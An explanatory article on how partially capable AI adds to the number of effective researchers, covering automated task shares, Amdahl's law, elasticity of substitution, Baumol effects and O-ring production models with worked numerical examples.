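# Partial automation of research: how AI that does only some tasks adds to the number of effective researchers

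## What does it mean to automate part of research?

Partial automation of research means that machines, today mostly AI systems, do some of the tasks in a research project while people do the rest. In a broad sense this is old. Telescopes and microscopes let people see more than the naked eye could, and computers took over most of the arithmetic. AI systems now also write code, search the literature and propose hypotheses, and economists and AI companies have begun to ask how many additional researchers such a system is equivalent to. The answer depends largely on the tasks people still have to do.

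### A project as a set of tasks

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats research as a collection of tasks, which we can define as broadly or narrowly as the purpose requires. In an experimental science, a broad list would include choosing a question, reading earlier findings, designing a study, running the experiments, writing the code, analysing the data, writing up the results and checking them. Researchers return to earlier tasks many times during a real project.

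One of Jones's examples is the search for a cancer drug. A team first has to identify a mutation that drives the tumour and decide that the protein it alters is a worthwhile target. Then it works out the protein's structure, the three-dimensional shape into which its amino acid chain folds. Shape alone does not determine what the protein does, because cells later attach phosphate groups that change how active it is. The team therefore needs laboratory work to learn what the protein does, for instance cryo-electron microscopy (which images frozen molecules) and mass spectrometry (which identifies molecules by their mass). Next, the team looks for a compound that disrupts the protein's pathway strongly enough without too many side effects. It tests candidates in cells, then in animals, then in people.

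AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts a protein's structure from its amino-acid sequence, does one task on this list extremely well, and its makers won a Nobel Prize for it. Jones thinks a radical improvement like this in a narrow set of tasks does not by itself speed up drug design as a whole very much. Researchers get the structure sooner, but the animal study takes as long as it did before. Blekhman calculates in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that if reading and thinking up hypotheses take 5% of a project's time, doing them a hundred times faster shortens the project by slightly less than 5%.

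Why can machines do some of these tasks and not others? Musslick, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Automating the practice of science*, give four reasons why a task may resist:

- The inputs are scattered or subjective. A scientist choosing a question draws on colleagues' opinions, the news and funding announcements.
- The computation is too large. The number of experiments that might test a hypothesis grows exponentially with the number of things one could vary.
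- The task needs difficult hardware, as an invasive brain recording does.
- Nobody can state the goal precisely enough to give it to a machine. Which of two scientific models is better can be a matter of taste.

These obstacles can change. For example, large, cheap datasets made it possible to search for scientific equations with machine learning, where earlier programs had relied on brute force. Musslick and colleagues also argue that people should stay involved in some tasks regardless of what machines can do, because which research is worth doing depends on what people need and value.

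### Effective researchers and the automated share

An organisation's number of *effective researchers* is the number of human researchers it would need, working without AI, to produce the same research input as its mix of people and AI. Some economists call these "researcher-equivalents". If a laboratory of 100 people with AI tools does as much research work as 130 people would without them, it has 130 effective researchers, of which the AI adds 30.

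The *automated share* is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do without a person, with each task weighted by the human labour it took before automation. If the drug project used to take 10,000 hours of work, and AI can now do tasks that used to take 3,000 of them, the automated share is 30%. The remaining 70% consists of *human-only tasks*. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), an economic model of AI research, also weights tasks by labour hours. Without weights, a long list of five-minute chores would count for more than a month of lab work. The hours have to be measured before automation because people afterwards spend most of their time on tasks AI cannot do, so a share based on their new hours would be close to zero.

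The definition requires AI to do the work "without a person". A coding assistant that halves the time a scientist needs for an analysis is valuable, but the analysis still takes human hours, and a thousand more copies of the assistant will not remove them. Figures from the AI company Anthropic about its own research show the difference between helping with work and doing it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites the company's estimate that AI at least "collaborates" in more than 90% of the work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that in August 2026 AI completed only 26% of the work with just high-level human supervision. Both figures are the company's own ratings. Reading the first as the automated share would wrongly suggest that people had little left to do.

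In practice, the line between automating a task and helping with it is blurry, because a task can often be split in two. If AI drafts the analysis code and a scientist reviews it, a list of research tasks could include this work as a single task done with AI help, or as two tasks, with the drafting automated and the reviewing done only by humans.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) distinguishes *augmentation*, where a person with AI does better than the person alone, from *synergy*, where the pair does better than either would alone. It cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people with AI did better on average than people without it, but significantly worse than the better of the two working alone. Gains were more likely in open-ended work, such as creating content. So adding the weaker of the two can make the result worse, whether that is the person or the AI.

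### Why the remaining tasks limit the rest

Most research tasks are what economists call *complements*, meaning that more of one can't fully make up for a lack of another. For example, a thousand well-chosen candidate compounds can't replace a toxicity test. So an AI that does some research tasks superbly usually can't make up for its inability to do others. A *bottleneck* is a task so scarce that it limits the whole project, however abundant the others become.

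The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At zero, tasks combine in fixed proportions. If a protocol requires exactly one assay for each compound, doubling the compounds without doubling the assays gains nothing. Between zero and one, tasks can partly replace each other. A team with excellent computer predictions can choose compounds better and test fewer of them, but it cannot stop testing. Above one, the tasks are substitutes, and enough of one could replace the other altogether.

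Computing gives a reason to think that the elasticity in research is low. Benjamin Jones remarks that inverting a large matrix for a regression (a standard step in statistics) would take him a lifetime by hand but takes his computer a minute, and that economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, explains that people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test, and he calls these slow steps "weak links". Someone with a desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but is not 100 million times more productive.

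*Automation, Partial and Full* (Growiec, 2021) uses a mathematical model to show that when machines take over some steps of a complex task, demand for human work on the remaining steps rises. It falls once machines can do the whole task. During the partial stage, people who do the steps only humans can do become more valuable, and their scarcity holds back further growth.

AI can fail at easy tasks and succeed at hard ones, which makes partial automation harder to plan. Researchers call the uneven boundary of its abilities the *jagged frontier*. The phrase comes from a 2023 field experiment with management consultants, and *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* (2026) applies it to social science. In the experiment, consultants with GPT-4, then a leading language model, did better on tasks inside the boundary. They did worse on tasks outside it, because the boundary was hard to see and they relied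 on the AI where it was weak.

AI research also has a jagged frontier. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems, working autonomously, have produced better solutions than human experts to one AI safety research problem. They also report that GPT-6, an OpenAI model, fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete, though the researchers may need hours or days. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) gave AI research agents much the same context that the researchers behind 152 prominent machine-learning papers had. The agents frequently failed to reconstruct the key decisions at several stages of the work. This is weaker evidence of inability than it may seem, because a decision that differs from the researchers' isn't necessarily worse.

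### Why people want to count researchers

Interest in the number of researchers comes from a finding that progress takes more and more of them to sustain. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues (2020) treat long-run growth as the effective number of researchers multiplied by their research productivity, roughly the growth that each researcher yields. Across the industries, products and firms they examined, research effort was rising substantially while productivity was falling sharply. Their best-known case is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors that fit on a computer chip. Sustaining that doubling had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so each was contributing about an eighteenth as much to it.

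The finding depends on measuring progress in percentages. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the paper, reasonably questions that benchmark. A doubling today adds far more transistors to a chip than a doubling in 1971 did, so a researcher's yearly contribution in transistors has grown. But anyone who wants steady percentage growth still has to keep finding more researchers, and the supply of people is limited. The blog Nintil interprets the result to mean that the United States spends more and more to get the same yearly progress, and adds that a follow-up study found the same pattern outside the United States.

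AI looks like a way around that limit because software is easy to copy. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level at AI research, and if it costs about as much to run as today's systems, a single leading AI developer's computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. Such companies now employ thousands.

### A million copies are not a million researchers

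Suppose the condition fails, and AI can do only half the tasks. A laboratory of 100 people, whose tasks combine in fixed proportions, gets a million copies of an AI, each as fast as one researcher at the automated tasks. The 100 people move to the human-only half, where they can now get through twice as much, so the laboratory does the work of 200 researchers. It needs only about 100 of the copies to keep pace with its people, and the other 999,900 add nothing to its output.

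So a million copies are worth 100 additional researchers. The gain is larger if the proportions are less rigid, but as long as the tasks are complements, it has a limit that depends on the supply of human hours and the share of tasks that need them. Benjamin Jones reaches a similar conclusion about the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has imagined. With bottlenecks of the strength Jones thinks typical, even an unlimited number of geniuses would not speed up research tenfold if more than half of the research tasks that people now do were beyond them.

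A headcount also treats more researchers as a substitute for better ones. Tadepalli points out that the usual growth models add up research labour on a single scale, which implies that some number of first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He reasonably finds this implausible. If none of the students can do a task, adding more of them does not help, and neither does running more copies of a model that cannot do it.

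This makes figures on AI effort easy to misread. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* reports that OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour in November 2026. This ratio measures how much work the agents were doing, so it doesn't imply that each researcher had gained 5.7 colleagues. The gain in effective researchers could have been large or modest, depending on which tasks the agents could take over and what the human researchers then did.

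### Research input and the rate of discovery

The number of effective researchers measures the input to research, and doubling it need not double the number of discoveries. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains why by comparing research with a factory. A factory that doubles all its inputs can make twice as many goods, if only by duplicating what it already does. But when two research teams do the same work, they produce only one team's worth of new results.

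Some overlap between parallel teams is hard to avoid, and copies of one AI model may be especially prone to it because their biases are so similar. Trammell suggests that quantum mechanics might have progressed more slowly with a hundred copies of Einstein than with one Einstein and one Bohr, who thought differently. Some work must also happen in sequence. A team cannot choose its second experiment until it has seen the result of the first, and adding researchers does not make cells grow faster.

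Ideas also tend to get harder to find, as Bloom and colleagues measured, because each can be found only once and people tend to find the easy ones early. Tadepalli gives two examples from AI: removing duplicated text from training data, and finding the right balance between a model's size and the amount of training data. Both were large improvements that can't be made again. Even a permanent doubling of effective researchers could therefore bring a burst of discoveries followed by a slower pace.

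Automated researchers might suffer less from some of this than people do. New copies can start with everything the earlier ones knew, and they can share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expects this to allow a large but finite one-time increase in how many researchers can usefully work in parallel. He thinks researchers have barely studied how large that increase would be. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed period, to see at what group size the additional agents mostly repeat each other's work.

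## How many researchers is a partly capable AI worth?

The laboratory with a million copies of an AI gained only 100 effective researchers because AI could do half of its tasks and the tasks combined in fixed proportions. Changing either assumption can greatly change the result. Suppose an organisation has 1,000 researchers and enough computing power to run AI labour worth another 1,000,000 on the tasks that AI can do. It could have anywhere from 1,000 effective researchers, the same as without AI, to more than a million, depending on the share of tasks automated, how well tasks substitute for each other, and whether people can move to different work.

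### Amdahl's law

A simple upper limit comes from computer engineering. In the 1960s, Gene Amdahl of IBM disagreed with the many engineers who thought the way to make computers faster was to have many processors work on a problem in parallel. Amdahl (1967) pointed out that about 40% of the instructions computers executed were for managing data, and that this work seemed to be sequential, so more processors would not speed it up. He thought a specialised machine might halve the number of these instructions, but almost certainly not cut it to a third. Between 13% and 20% of the original work would then remain sequential, so even if everything else took no time, the computer would be only about five to seven times as fast.

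Amdahl's paper contains no equations. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, writes the argument as a formula. If a fraction s of the work is sequential and N processors share the rest, the speed-up is

1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

With more and more processors, the second term in the denominator shrinks to nothing and the speed-up approaches 1/s.

In research, the human-only tasks correspond to the sequential work. If AI does a share α of the work instantly, people still have to do the remaining 1 − α, so output can rise by a factor of at most 1/(1 − α). Automating half the work can at most double output, while automating 90% can raise it at most tenfold and automating 99% at most a hundredfold. For the organisation with 1,000 people, these limits are 2,000, 10,000 and 100,000 effective researchers. The limit doubles whenever the human-only share halves, so going from 98% to 99% automation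 doubles it, just as going from nothing to 50% does.

Gustafson thought engineers were misusing Amdahl's law. At Sandia National Laboratories, his group ran three engineering and physics simulations on 1,024 processors. The sequential part was 0.4% to 0.8% of the work, for which the law predicts a speed-up of roughly 110 to 200 times. The group reported speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021 times. It had given the larger computer a larger problem, for instance by using a finer grid, rather than running the same problem faster. People with more computing power generally do the same. The parallel work grew with the number of processors, while sequential work such as loading the program stayed the same.

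Research teams similarly run more analyses when each one takes less effort. However, Gustafson's figure measures the amount of calculation, and a simulation with a thousand times as many grid points need not be a thousand times as informative. Amdahl's law in effect treats the extra calculation as worthless unless the sequential work grows too, whereas Gustafson's measure counts it in full. Most research presumably falls somewhere between these extremes, and the elasticity of substitution, σ, describes its position.

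### People and AI in one formula

Tadepalli derives a formula for these intermediate cases. His model has a very large number of research tasks with equal weight in hours. People can do all of them, and AI can do a share α. On the tasks that AI can do, its labour simply adds to human labour. Research output is a kind of average across tasks in which those with the least labour count most, and a lower σ makes them count more.

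Besides α and σ, the formula needs L, the number of people, and X, the amount of AI labour measured in researchers. X depends on how much computing power is available to run AI and how much research work each unit of computing power produces.

How should the organisation divide this labour? More hours on any one task bring less and less, so it does best to spread AI evenly over the tasks that AI can do. Each of them then gets X/α. As long as AI labour is plentiful, this is more than people could supply to any human-only task, so people should leave the automated tasks altogether. Each human-only task gets L/(1 − α). Putting the two groups of tasks together gives the number of effective researchers:

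R = [α^(1/σ) · X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − α)^(1/σ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

This is easier to read at σ = 0.5, where it becomes

R = 1 / (α²/X + (1 − α)²/L)

For the example organisation with half its tasks automated, the AI term in the denominator is 0.25/1,000,000 and the human term is 0.25/1,000. The human term is a thousand times larger and determines almost the whole result, which is about 4,000 effective researchers. The same calculation for other automated shares and elasticities gives these numbers of effective researchers:

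| Automated share | σ near 0 (fixed proportions) | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,000 | 4,000 | 63,000 |
| 90% | 10,000 | 92,500 | 694,000 |
| 99% | 100,000 | 926,000 | 987,000 |

With fixed proportions, the formula reproduces Amdahl's law. At σ = 0.5, the same AI is worth twice as many researchers as under fixed proportions when it automates 50% of tasks, and about nine times as many when it automates 90% or 99%. Nobody has estimated σ for research tasks directly, and Tadepalli borrows a value of 0.61 from another model of AI automation. At that value, automating 90% of tasks gives about 207,000 effective researchers, compared with 92,500 at σ = 0.5.

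If AI labour were unlimited, the first term of the general formula would vanish and leave

L(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

This is the *ceiling*, the most research input the organisation can get at a given automated share. At σ = 0.5 the exponent is −2, so the ceiling is 4 times the number of people at an automated share of 50%, 100 times at 90% and 10,000 times at 99%. At σ = 1 there is no ceiling, but research input grows less than proportionally with AI labour. With half the tasks automated, 100 times as much AI labour gives 10 times as many effective researchers.

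Whether the organisation gains more from extra AI researchers or extra people depends on how close it is to the ceiling. At σ = 0.5 and an automated share of 50%, it is almost at the ceiling, so a second million AI researchers would add two effective researchers, while a second thousand people would add almost 4,000. At an automated share of 99%, the ceiling is ten million, far above what the AI labour can support. A second million AI researchers would then add about 769,000 effective researchers, and a second thousand people only about 45,000.

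AI that helps people can therefore be more valuable than additional AI that works alone. An assistant that makes people 25% faster at the human-only tasks has the same effect in the formula as hiring 250 more people. At an automated share of 50%, it adds about 1,000 effective researchers, which no amount of additional AI labour on the automated half could do. Amdahl similarly thought that effort on parallel processing in computers was wasted unless sequential processing improved by nearly as much.

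The model leaves out several limits on real research. It treats doing a task very well as equivalent to doing it adequately at low cost, so a brilliant analysis counts the same as some number of ordinary ones. It uses computing power only to run AI researchers, although AI research also needs computing power for experiments, which Tadepalli calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. The numbers in the table therefore cover only labour, and a shortage of equipment or materials could keep the organisation well below them.

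### What people do after automation

Much of the gain in these figures comes from *reallocation*, the movement of people from automated tasks to human-only tasks. Suppose half the tasks are automated, AI labour is unlimited, and everyone keeps doing the same work as before. At σ = 0.5, research input doubles, because the abundant labour on automated tasks partly makes up for the unchanged labour on human-only tasks. If the 500 people whose tasks were automated then join the 500 on human-only tasks, labour on those tasks doubles and research input doubles again, to four times the original.

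Without reallocation, the ceiling is L(1 − α)^(−σ/(1−σ)). Reallocation multiplies it by 1/(1 − α), whatever the value of σ, so it raises the ceiling tenfold when AI can do 90% of the tasks and a hundredfold when it can do 99%. In the example organisation, where AI labour is worth a million researchers and σ is 0.5, the total without reallocation would be about 9,900 instead of 92,500 when AI can do 90% of the tasks, and about 91,000 instead of 926,000 when it can do 99%.

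With fixed proportions and no reallocation, the ceiling is L. AI adds nothing until it can do every task, because people do no more of the tasks that hold up the rest than they did before. All of the gain in Amdahl's law therefore comes from reallocation. A processor that finishes one instruction goes straight on to the next, and applying the law to research means assuming that researchers can do the same.

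An automated share of 50% thus gives a doubling either if tasks are needed in fixed proportions and people move to the tasks that remain, or if σ = 0.5 and people do not move. Benjamin Jones associates Amdahl's law with an elasticity of 0.5 because the law takes a harmonic mean of the speeds of a computer's parts. Someone who used 0.5 for that reason and also let people move would get a fourfold gain, twice what Amdahl's law allows.

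Tadepalli's formula assumes complete reallocation, with every person equally productive at every task, but real researchers are specialists. A statistician whose analyses AI takes over cannot immediately switch to running animal studies, and the animal facility may have no room for more studies. Over several years, an organisation can retrain people and hire differently. The gain may therefore be close to the figures without reallocation soon after automation, and rise towards the formula's figures later.

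### When the gains wait for the last tasks

Charles Jones argues in *AI and Our Economic Future* that faster economic growth requires machines to take over the vast majority of the weak links, which delays the large gains. He is writing about the whole economy, not just research. Certain conditions must hold for the gains from partly automating research to stay modest until AI can do the last task.

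The lower the elasticity of substitution between tasks, the more of the gain comes only when AI can do nearly all of them. With fixed proportions, the example organisation has 100,000 effective researchers when AI can do 99% of the tasks and about a million when it can do all of them, so roughly nine-tenths of the gain comes from automating the last 1%. At σ = 0.5, less than a tenth does. Even with fixed proportions, the organisation does ten times as much research when AI can do 90% of the tasks, which is a large change by ordinary standards. The gains from partial automation are smaller if people cannot switch tasks, and if proportions are also fixed, there are none.

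Scarce AI labour can also keep the gains small. As AI learns to do more tasks, the organisation has to spread the same AI labour over more of them. Eventually an automated task gets less labour than a human-only task, and some people should go back to help with the automated ones. From then on, people and AI together can give every task the same amount of labour, so the number of effective researchers is the sum of human and AI labour, R = L + X.

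This happens once the automated share reaches α = X/(L + X). With 1,000 people and AI labour worth 1,000,000 researchers, that threshold is 99.9%, and the organisation never has more than 1,001,000 effective researchers. If its computing power could run AI labour worth only 1,000 researchers, the threshold would be 50%. The organisation would then have 2,000 effective researchers at an automated share of 50%, 90% or 99%, whatever the elasticity. To benefit from AI that can do more tasks, it would need more computing power or AI that takes less computing power to run.

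### Baumol's argument

Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, described a similar movement of labour across an economy. He divided the economy into a progressive sector, such as manufacturing, where output per hour rises steadily, and a stagnant sector, where it rises only occasionally. His extreme example of a stagnant activity was live music. A half-hour horn quintet takes two and a half hours of labour to perform, and critics would object to an attempt to use less.

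Wages in the two sectors have to rise together in the long run, because otherwise people would leave the sector that pays less. In manufacturing, the additional output pays for the higher wages, but live music has no additional output to pay for them. The cost of a performance therefore keeps rising relative to the cost of an air conditioner, even though the musicians are no less efficient than before.

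The outcome depends on how buyers respond. They may buy less of the stagnant product until it becomes a small luxury trade, as happened with hand-worked furniture. But if the economy keeps producing the two kinds of output in the same proportion, a growing share of workers has to work in the stagnant sector, and overall growth falls towards zero. If productivity in the progressive sector grows at 2% a year and workers start evenly split between the sectors, Baumol's equations give overall growth of 1% a year at first. After about 110 years, 90% of workers are in the stagnant sector and growth is 0.2% a year.

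In research, the human-only tasks are the stagnant sector. As AI makes the other tasks cheaper, the human-only tasks take up a growing share of people's hours and of the budget, which is known as the *Baumol effect*. A laboratory whose spending on animal studies has risen from a third of its budget to two-thirds may still be running them as well as before.

The comparison is limited because Baumol's two sectors are fixed, whereas AI can move a research task from the stagnant group to the progressive one, which raises α in Tadepalli's formula. Baumol thought that an activity's technology largely determines its sector, and he emphasised services in which the labour is itself the product. Few research tasks are like that. People value a toxicity test for its result rather than the hours that went into it, so they would welcome a machine that could do it reliably.

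### Better machines or more automated tasks

Benjamin Jones's model separates the effect of improving AI at tasks it already does from the effect of extending it to new ones. In a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, *AI in Research & Development* (2026), he says that anyone predicting AI's effect on a field has to take a position on three things: the share of tasks it can do, how good it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

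The model assumes a research team with a fixed budget, which buys labour and machines at market prices to make as much progress as possible. Machines include telescopes and centrifuges as well as AI. Jones describes the strength of bottlenecks with a parameter θ, which converts to the elasticity of substitution by σ = 1/(1 − θ). The results below use his usual value of θ = −1, or σ = 0.5, unless otherwise noted.

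Labour accounts for about two-thirds of research spending in American and OECD figures, so Jones often assumes that machines account for one-third. With that share, making machines 1% more productive speeds up progress by about a third of a percent. Larger improvements bring proportionally smaller gains, because as machines improve, a research team spends less of its budget on them and more on people.

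If the machines become infinitely good at the tasks they already do, those tasks cost nothing, and the team can spend its whole budget on the tasks that used to get two-thirds of it. Progress becomes 2.25 times as fast. A factor of 1.5 comes from the machines' unlimited output, and another factor of 1.5 comes from also reallocating the money once spent on machines to human work.

But AI cannot replace some machines, such as particle accelerators. If AI can do only half of the machine tasks, making it infinitely good at them saves a sixth of the budget and speeds up progress by only 44%.

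Jones then considers machines that take over more tasks without getting any better. Suppose they do half of all research tasks for a third of the money. In his model, this means they are four times as cost-effective as people. If they took over all the remaining tasks at the same advantage, progress would become 2.25 times as fast. This matches the earlier figure only because of the starting values. If machines were barely cheaper than people, full automation would barely speed up progress, because the team would pay about as much for machines as it had for researchers.

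The large speedups require machines both to get better at the tasks they already do and to take over human tasks. If machines become infinitely good and also take over 25% of the tasks that people now do, progress becomes 4 times as fast; if they take over 90%, it becomes 225 times as fast. Both results include the factor of 2.25 from perfecting the machines the team already uses. Dividing by that factor leaves 1.78 and 100, the ceilings that Tadepalli's formula gives at automated shares of 25% and 90%. One model holds the number of people fixed and the other holds the budget fixed, but both give the same value for automating human tasks.

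The figure of 225 is a very generous upper limit, because it applies only if telescopes and centrifuges become infinitely productive along with the AI. If AI covers only half of the machine tasks and the other machines stay as they are, the same equations give about 18. Software and pure mathematics use little such equipment, so they could come closer to 225 than drug development or particle physics could.

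Jones also asks what it would take to speed up progress tenfold, a target he chose because the Industrial Revolution raised economic growth by a factor of about 10 to 20. Even infinitely good machines would have to take over about half of human tasks, the same threshold that limits Amodei's country of geniuses. Beyond that threshold, the more tasks the machines take over, the less productive they need to be. They need to become about 100 times as productive if they take over 60% of human tasks, but only about 10 times if they take over 80%.

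The threshold also depends on σ, which researchers know only roughly. A modest change in σ, to the value of 2/3 that Jones also considers, lowers the threshold in his equations from half of human tasks to about 30%.

All these multiples describe the initial acceleration. If ideas keep getting harder to find, the lasting effect on growth is smaller. Jones also warns that bottlenecks are probably nested. A field might solve its own bottlenecks and still contribute little to a broader goal that depends on other fields. For example, a cure for every cancer would leave people exposed to heart disease and dementia, so a very large increase in lifespan would need rapid progress on many diseases at once.

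### What the matrix example can show

Jones's main everyday evidence for strong bottlenecks is matrix inversion, which computers sped up far more than they sped up economics. The argument compares two ways of averaging inputs. If two equally important inputs both start at 1 and one grows without limit, their harmonic mean never exceeds 2, but their geometric mean (σ = 1) also grows without limit. Economics has had an explosion in one of its inputs but not in its results, so Jones concludes that research is much closer to the harmonic mean.

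This is weaker evidence than it seems, because matrix inversion was never as important an input as the rest of economics. Before computers, economists spent little of their time inverting matrices, and they could not invert large ones at all. Suppose that such calculations took 1% of their research time. A millionfold improvement would then speed up economics by about 15% at σ = 1 and by about 2% at σ = 0.5. Nobody can measure progress in economics accurately enough to tell these apart over several decades. The example is still evidence against tasks being good substitutes, since above σ = 1 a large enough improvement in even a minor task would produce an explosion.

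Computers also created new work for economists, who could now run thousands of regressions and had to decide which ones to believe. The economist Bronwyn Hall makes a related point about particle physics in her discussion of Jones's paper. Computing transformed some of the field's key tasks, but people still do a large share of the important ones. Jones adds that new tools may create new human tasks. If AI creates such tasks too, the automated share will rise more slowly than a fixed list of today's tasks would suggest, and people could remain a bottleneck even if σ is fairly high.

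## What if every step has to go right?

The formula for effective researchers counts only amounts of work, but sometimes no amount of work makes up for a step done badly. If a technician mislabels the samples, more statistical analysis will not fix the experiment. Economists use a different model for this kind of work, in which the quality of each step matters more than the labour that goes into it.

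### Qualities that multiply

Kremer (1993) named the model in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* after a part of the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle had thousands of components, and it exploded because one type, the O-rings, malfunctioned at the temperature on launch day.

In *O-ring production*, a product requires n tasks. A worker's quality at a task, q, is the share of the product's maximum value that survives, on average, when that worker does it. A q of 0.95 could mean that the worker does the task perfectly 95% of the time and ruins the product otherwise, or that the worker always takes 5% off its value. Expected output is proportional to

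q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Halving the quality of two tasks therefore cuts output by 75%, however good the other tasks are.

Suppose a research project has twenty steps and a failure at any of them ruins the result. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, the project succeeds 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time. A team could also use the greater reliability to attempt longer projects, since a project with about 100 steps at 99% succeeds as often as one with twenty steps at 95%. Kremer's model similarly predicts that firms whose workers make fewer mistakes will choose products that involve more tasks.

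These figures depend on what counts as a step. Kremer notes that we can describe a waiter as doing one task with a quality of 0.97, or three tasks with a quality of about 0.99 each. Listing the same work as more steps does not make it more likely to fail, so it would be wrong to assume 95% for each step however finely the work is divided. The calculation also assumes that failures are independent and that nobody repairs them. If failures are concentrated in harder projects, more projects will have none. If colleagues catch and correct half of the mistakes, the chance of success rises from 36% to 60%.

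When animal studies hold up a drug project, a second animal facility helps. But Kremer assumes that within one production process, more workers can't replace better ones, just as two mediocre chefs can't replace one good one, so adding workers doesn't fix a badly done step. If one of the twenty steps has a quality of 50% and the rest 95%, the result has 19% of its maximum value. Perfecting the other nineteen steps raises that to 50%, and any further gain has to come from improving the bad step.

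A team can still repeat the whole process, which helps if the step fails at random and someone can tell which run went well, but not if the person or AI doing the step makes the same mistake every time. Kremer's formula gives the same result in both cases because the average loss is the same, but the difference matters a lot to someone deciding whether to run a thousand copies of an AI.

### Doing fewer tasks better

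*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies this model to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others and does them better, which Gans and Goldfarb call the "focus" mechanism. Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* gives the example of a radiologist who no longer does routine triage and can spend more time on diagnoses that combine several kinds of evidence. This is a form of reallocation, but it raises the quality of the remaining work rather than the amount.

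In Imas's model, from *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs*, the quality of a task that a person does is proportional to the hours spent on it. All tasks are alike, so the person divides the time evenly. A machine does a task at a fixed quality, and the firm pays a fixed rent for each task it automates.

A machine can be useful even if it does a task worse than a person, because it frees the person to spend more time on the other tasks. In a simplified example, a job has four tasks, the quality of each equals the share of the person's time spent on it, and machines are free. Without machines, each task has a quality of 0.25, and output is their product, 0.25⁴, or 1/256. If a machine of quality θ does one task, the person can spend a third of their time on each of the other three, so output is θ/27. This is an improvement if θ is above 27/256, or about 0.105, which is less than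 half the person's original quality of 0.25 on that task.

With two tasks automated, the person spends half their time on each of the two remaining tasks and output is θ²/4, so automating the second task is worthwhile if θ is above 4/27, or 0.148. With three tasks automated, output is θ³, so automating the third is worthwhile if θ is above 0.25. Automating all four gives θ⁴, which is higher than θ³ only if θ is above 1.

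The table shows output in this example as a multiple of what the person produces without machines:

| Machine quality | One task automated | Two | Three | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| 0.25 | 2.4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 4.7 | 16 | 32 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 8.5 | 52 | 187 | 168 |

The last task is the hardest to hand over because the person is now spending all their time on it and doing it as well as they can. The time freed by automating it also can't improve anything else. A machine of quality 0.9 is much better than the person was at any task at the start, but giving it the last task still lowers output by 10%.

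Much of this carries over to the model Imas describes. If m tasks are still manual, automating one more raises output when the machine's quality exceeds (m − 1)^(m−1)/m^m of the quality the person could reach working full time on one task. In a job with many tasks, the first machine needs only about 37% of the person's current quality at the task it takes over. The requirement rises with each task automated, and for the last one the machine has to match the person's full-time quality.

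But the example leaves out the firm's costs. Imas argues that firms have the strongest incentive to automate the last task, because only then can they stop paying the worker. With a machine of quality 0.9, a firm would accept the 10% loss of output if the saved wages, minus the extra machine's rent, were worth more than the lost output. So automating the last task may be the most profitable, even though it is the hardest to automate without losing quality.

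The multiples in the table also don't measure the number of effective researchers. In the example, four people who each specialise in one task produce 256 times as much as one person who does all four, which is not credible for a real research team. The order of the thresholds is therefore more informative than the size of the gains.

### Why machines may have to come in bundles

When machines are free, the firm in the example automates one task at a time as they improve, but rent can make it better to automate several at once. Suppose a machine of quality 0.5 costs 8 units per task, where one unit is the value of what the person produces without machines. After rent, automating one task leaves −3.3 units, automating two leaves 0, and automating three leaves 8. The firm should therefore rent three machines, even though renting only one or two would leave it worse off than renting none.

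If the rent stays the same and machines improve gradually, the firm automates nothing until their quality reaches about 0.46, and then automates three tasks at once. Gans and Goldfarb similarly find that firms may have to automate tasks in bundles even when the quality of automation improves smoothly, because automating one task changes the return to automating the others. A laboratory that tests AI tools one by one could reject each one even though the whole set would be worth buying.

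They also find that partial automation can raise labour income, because the remaining human tasks become more valuable. In the four-task example, an extra 1% of the person's time initially raises output by about 4%. After a machine of quality 0.5 takes over one task, the same extra time raises output by only about 3%, but output is 4.7 times as large, so the extra time is worth about 3.6 times as much as before. A poor machine can raise output while reducing the value of the person's time. A machine of quality 0.12 raises output by 14% but makes extra time worth 15% less.

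Pay also depends on factors this calculation leaves out. Imas points out that if buyers want little more of a product when it gets cheaper, a firm needs fewer workers as they become more productive. Gans adds that the effect on wages becomes harder to predict once full automation is credible, because workers contribute more but employers also have a better alternative to employing them.

The focus mechanism depends on people being able to turn the time they save into better work. Andrey Fradkin and Seth Benzell raise some doubts about this in *The classic model that shows why AI exposure could increase wages*, a podcast episode about Kremer's paper. Benzell says that if height stopped mattering in basketball, he could not convert his height into agility. People may also take some of the saved time as leisure. Automation can still help people who don't reallocate their time if it removes their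 weakest point. Fradkin's example is a scientist who writes poorly in English and now has ChatGPT to help.

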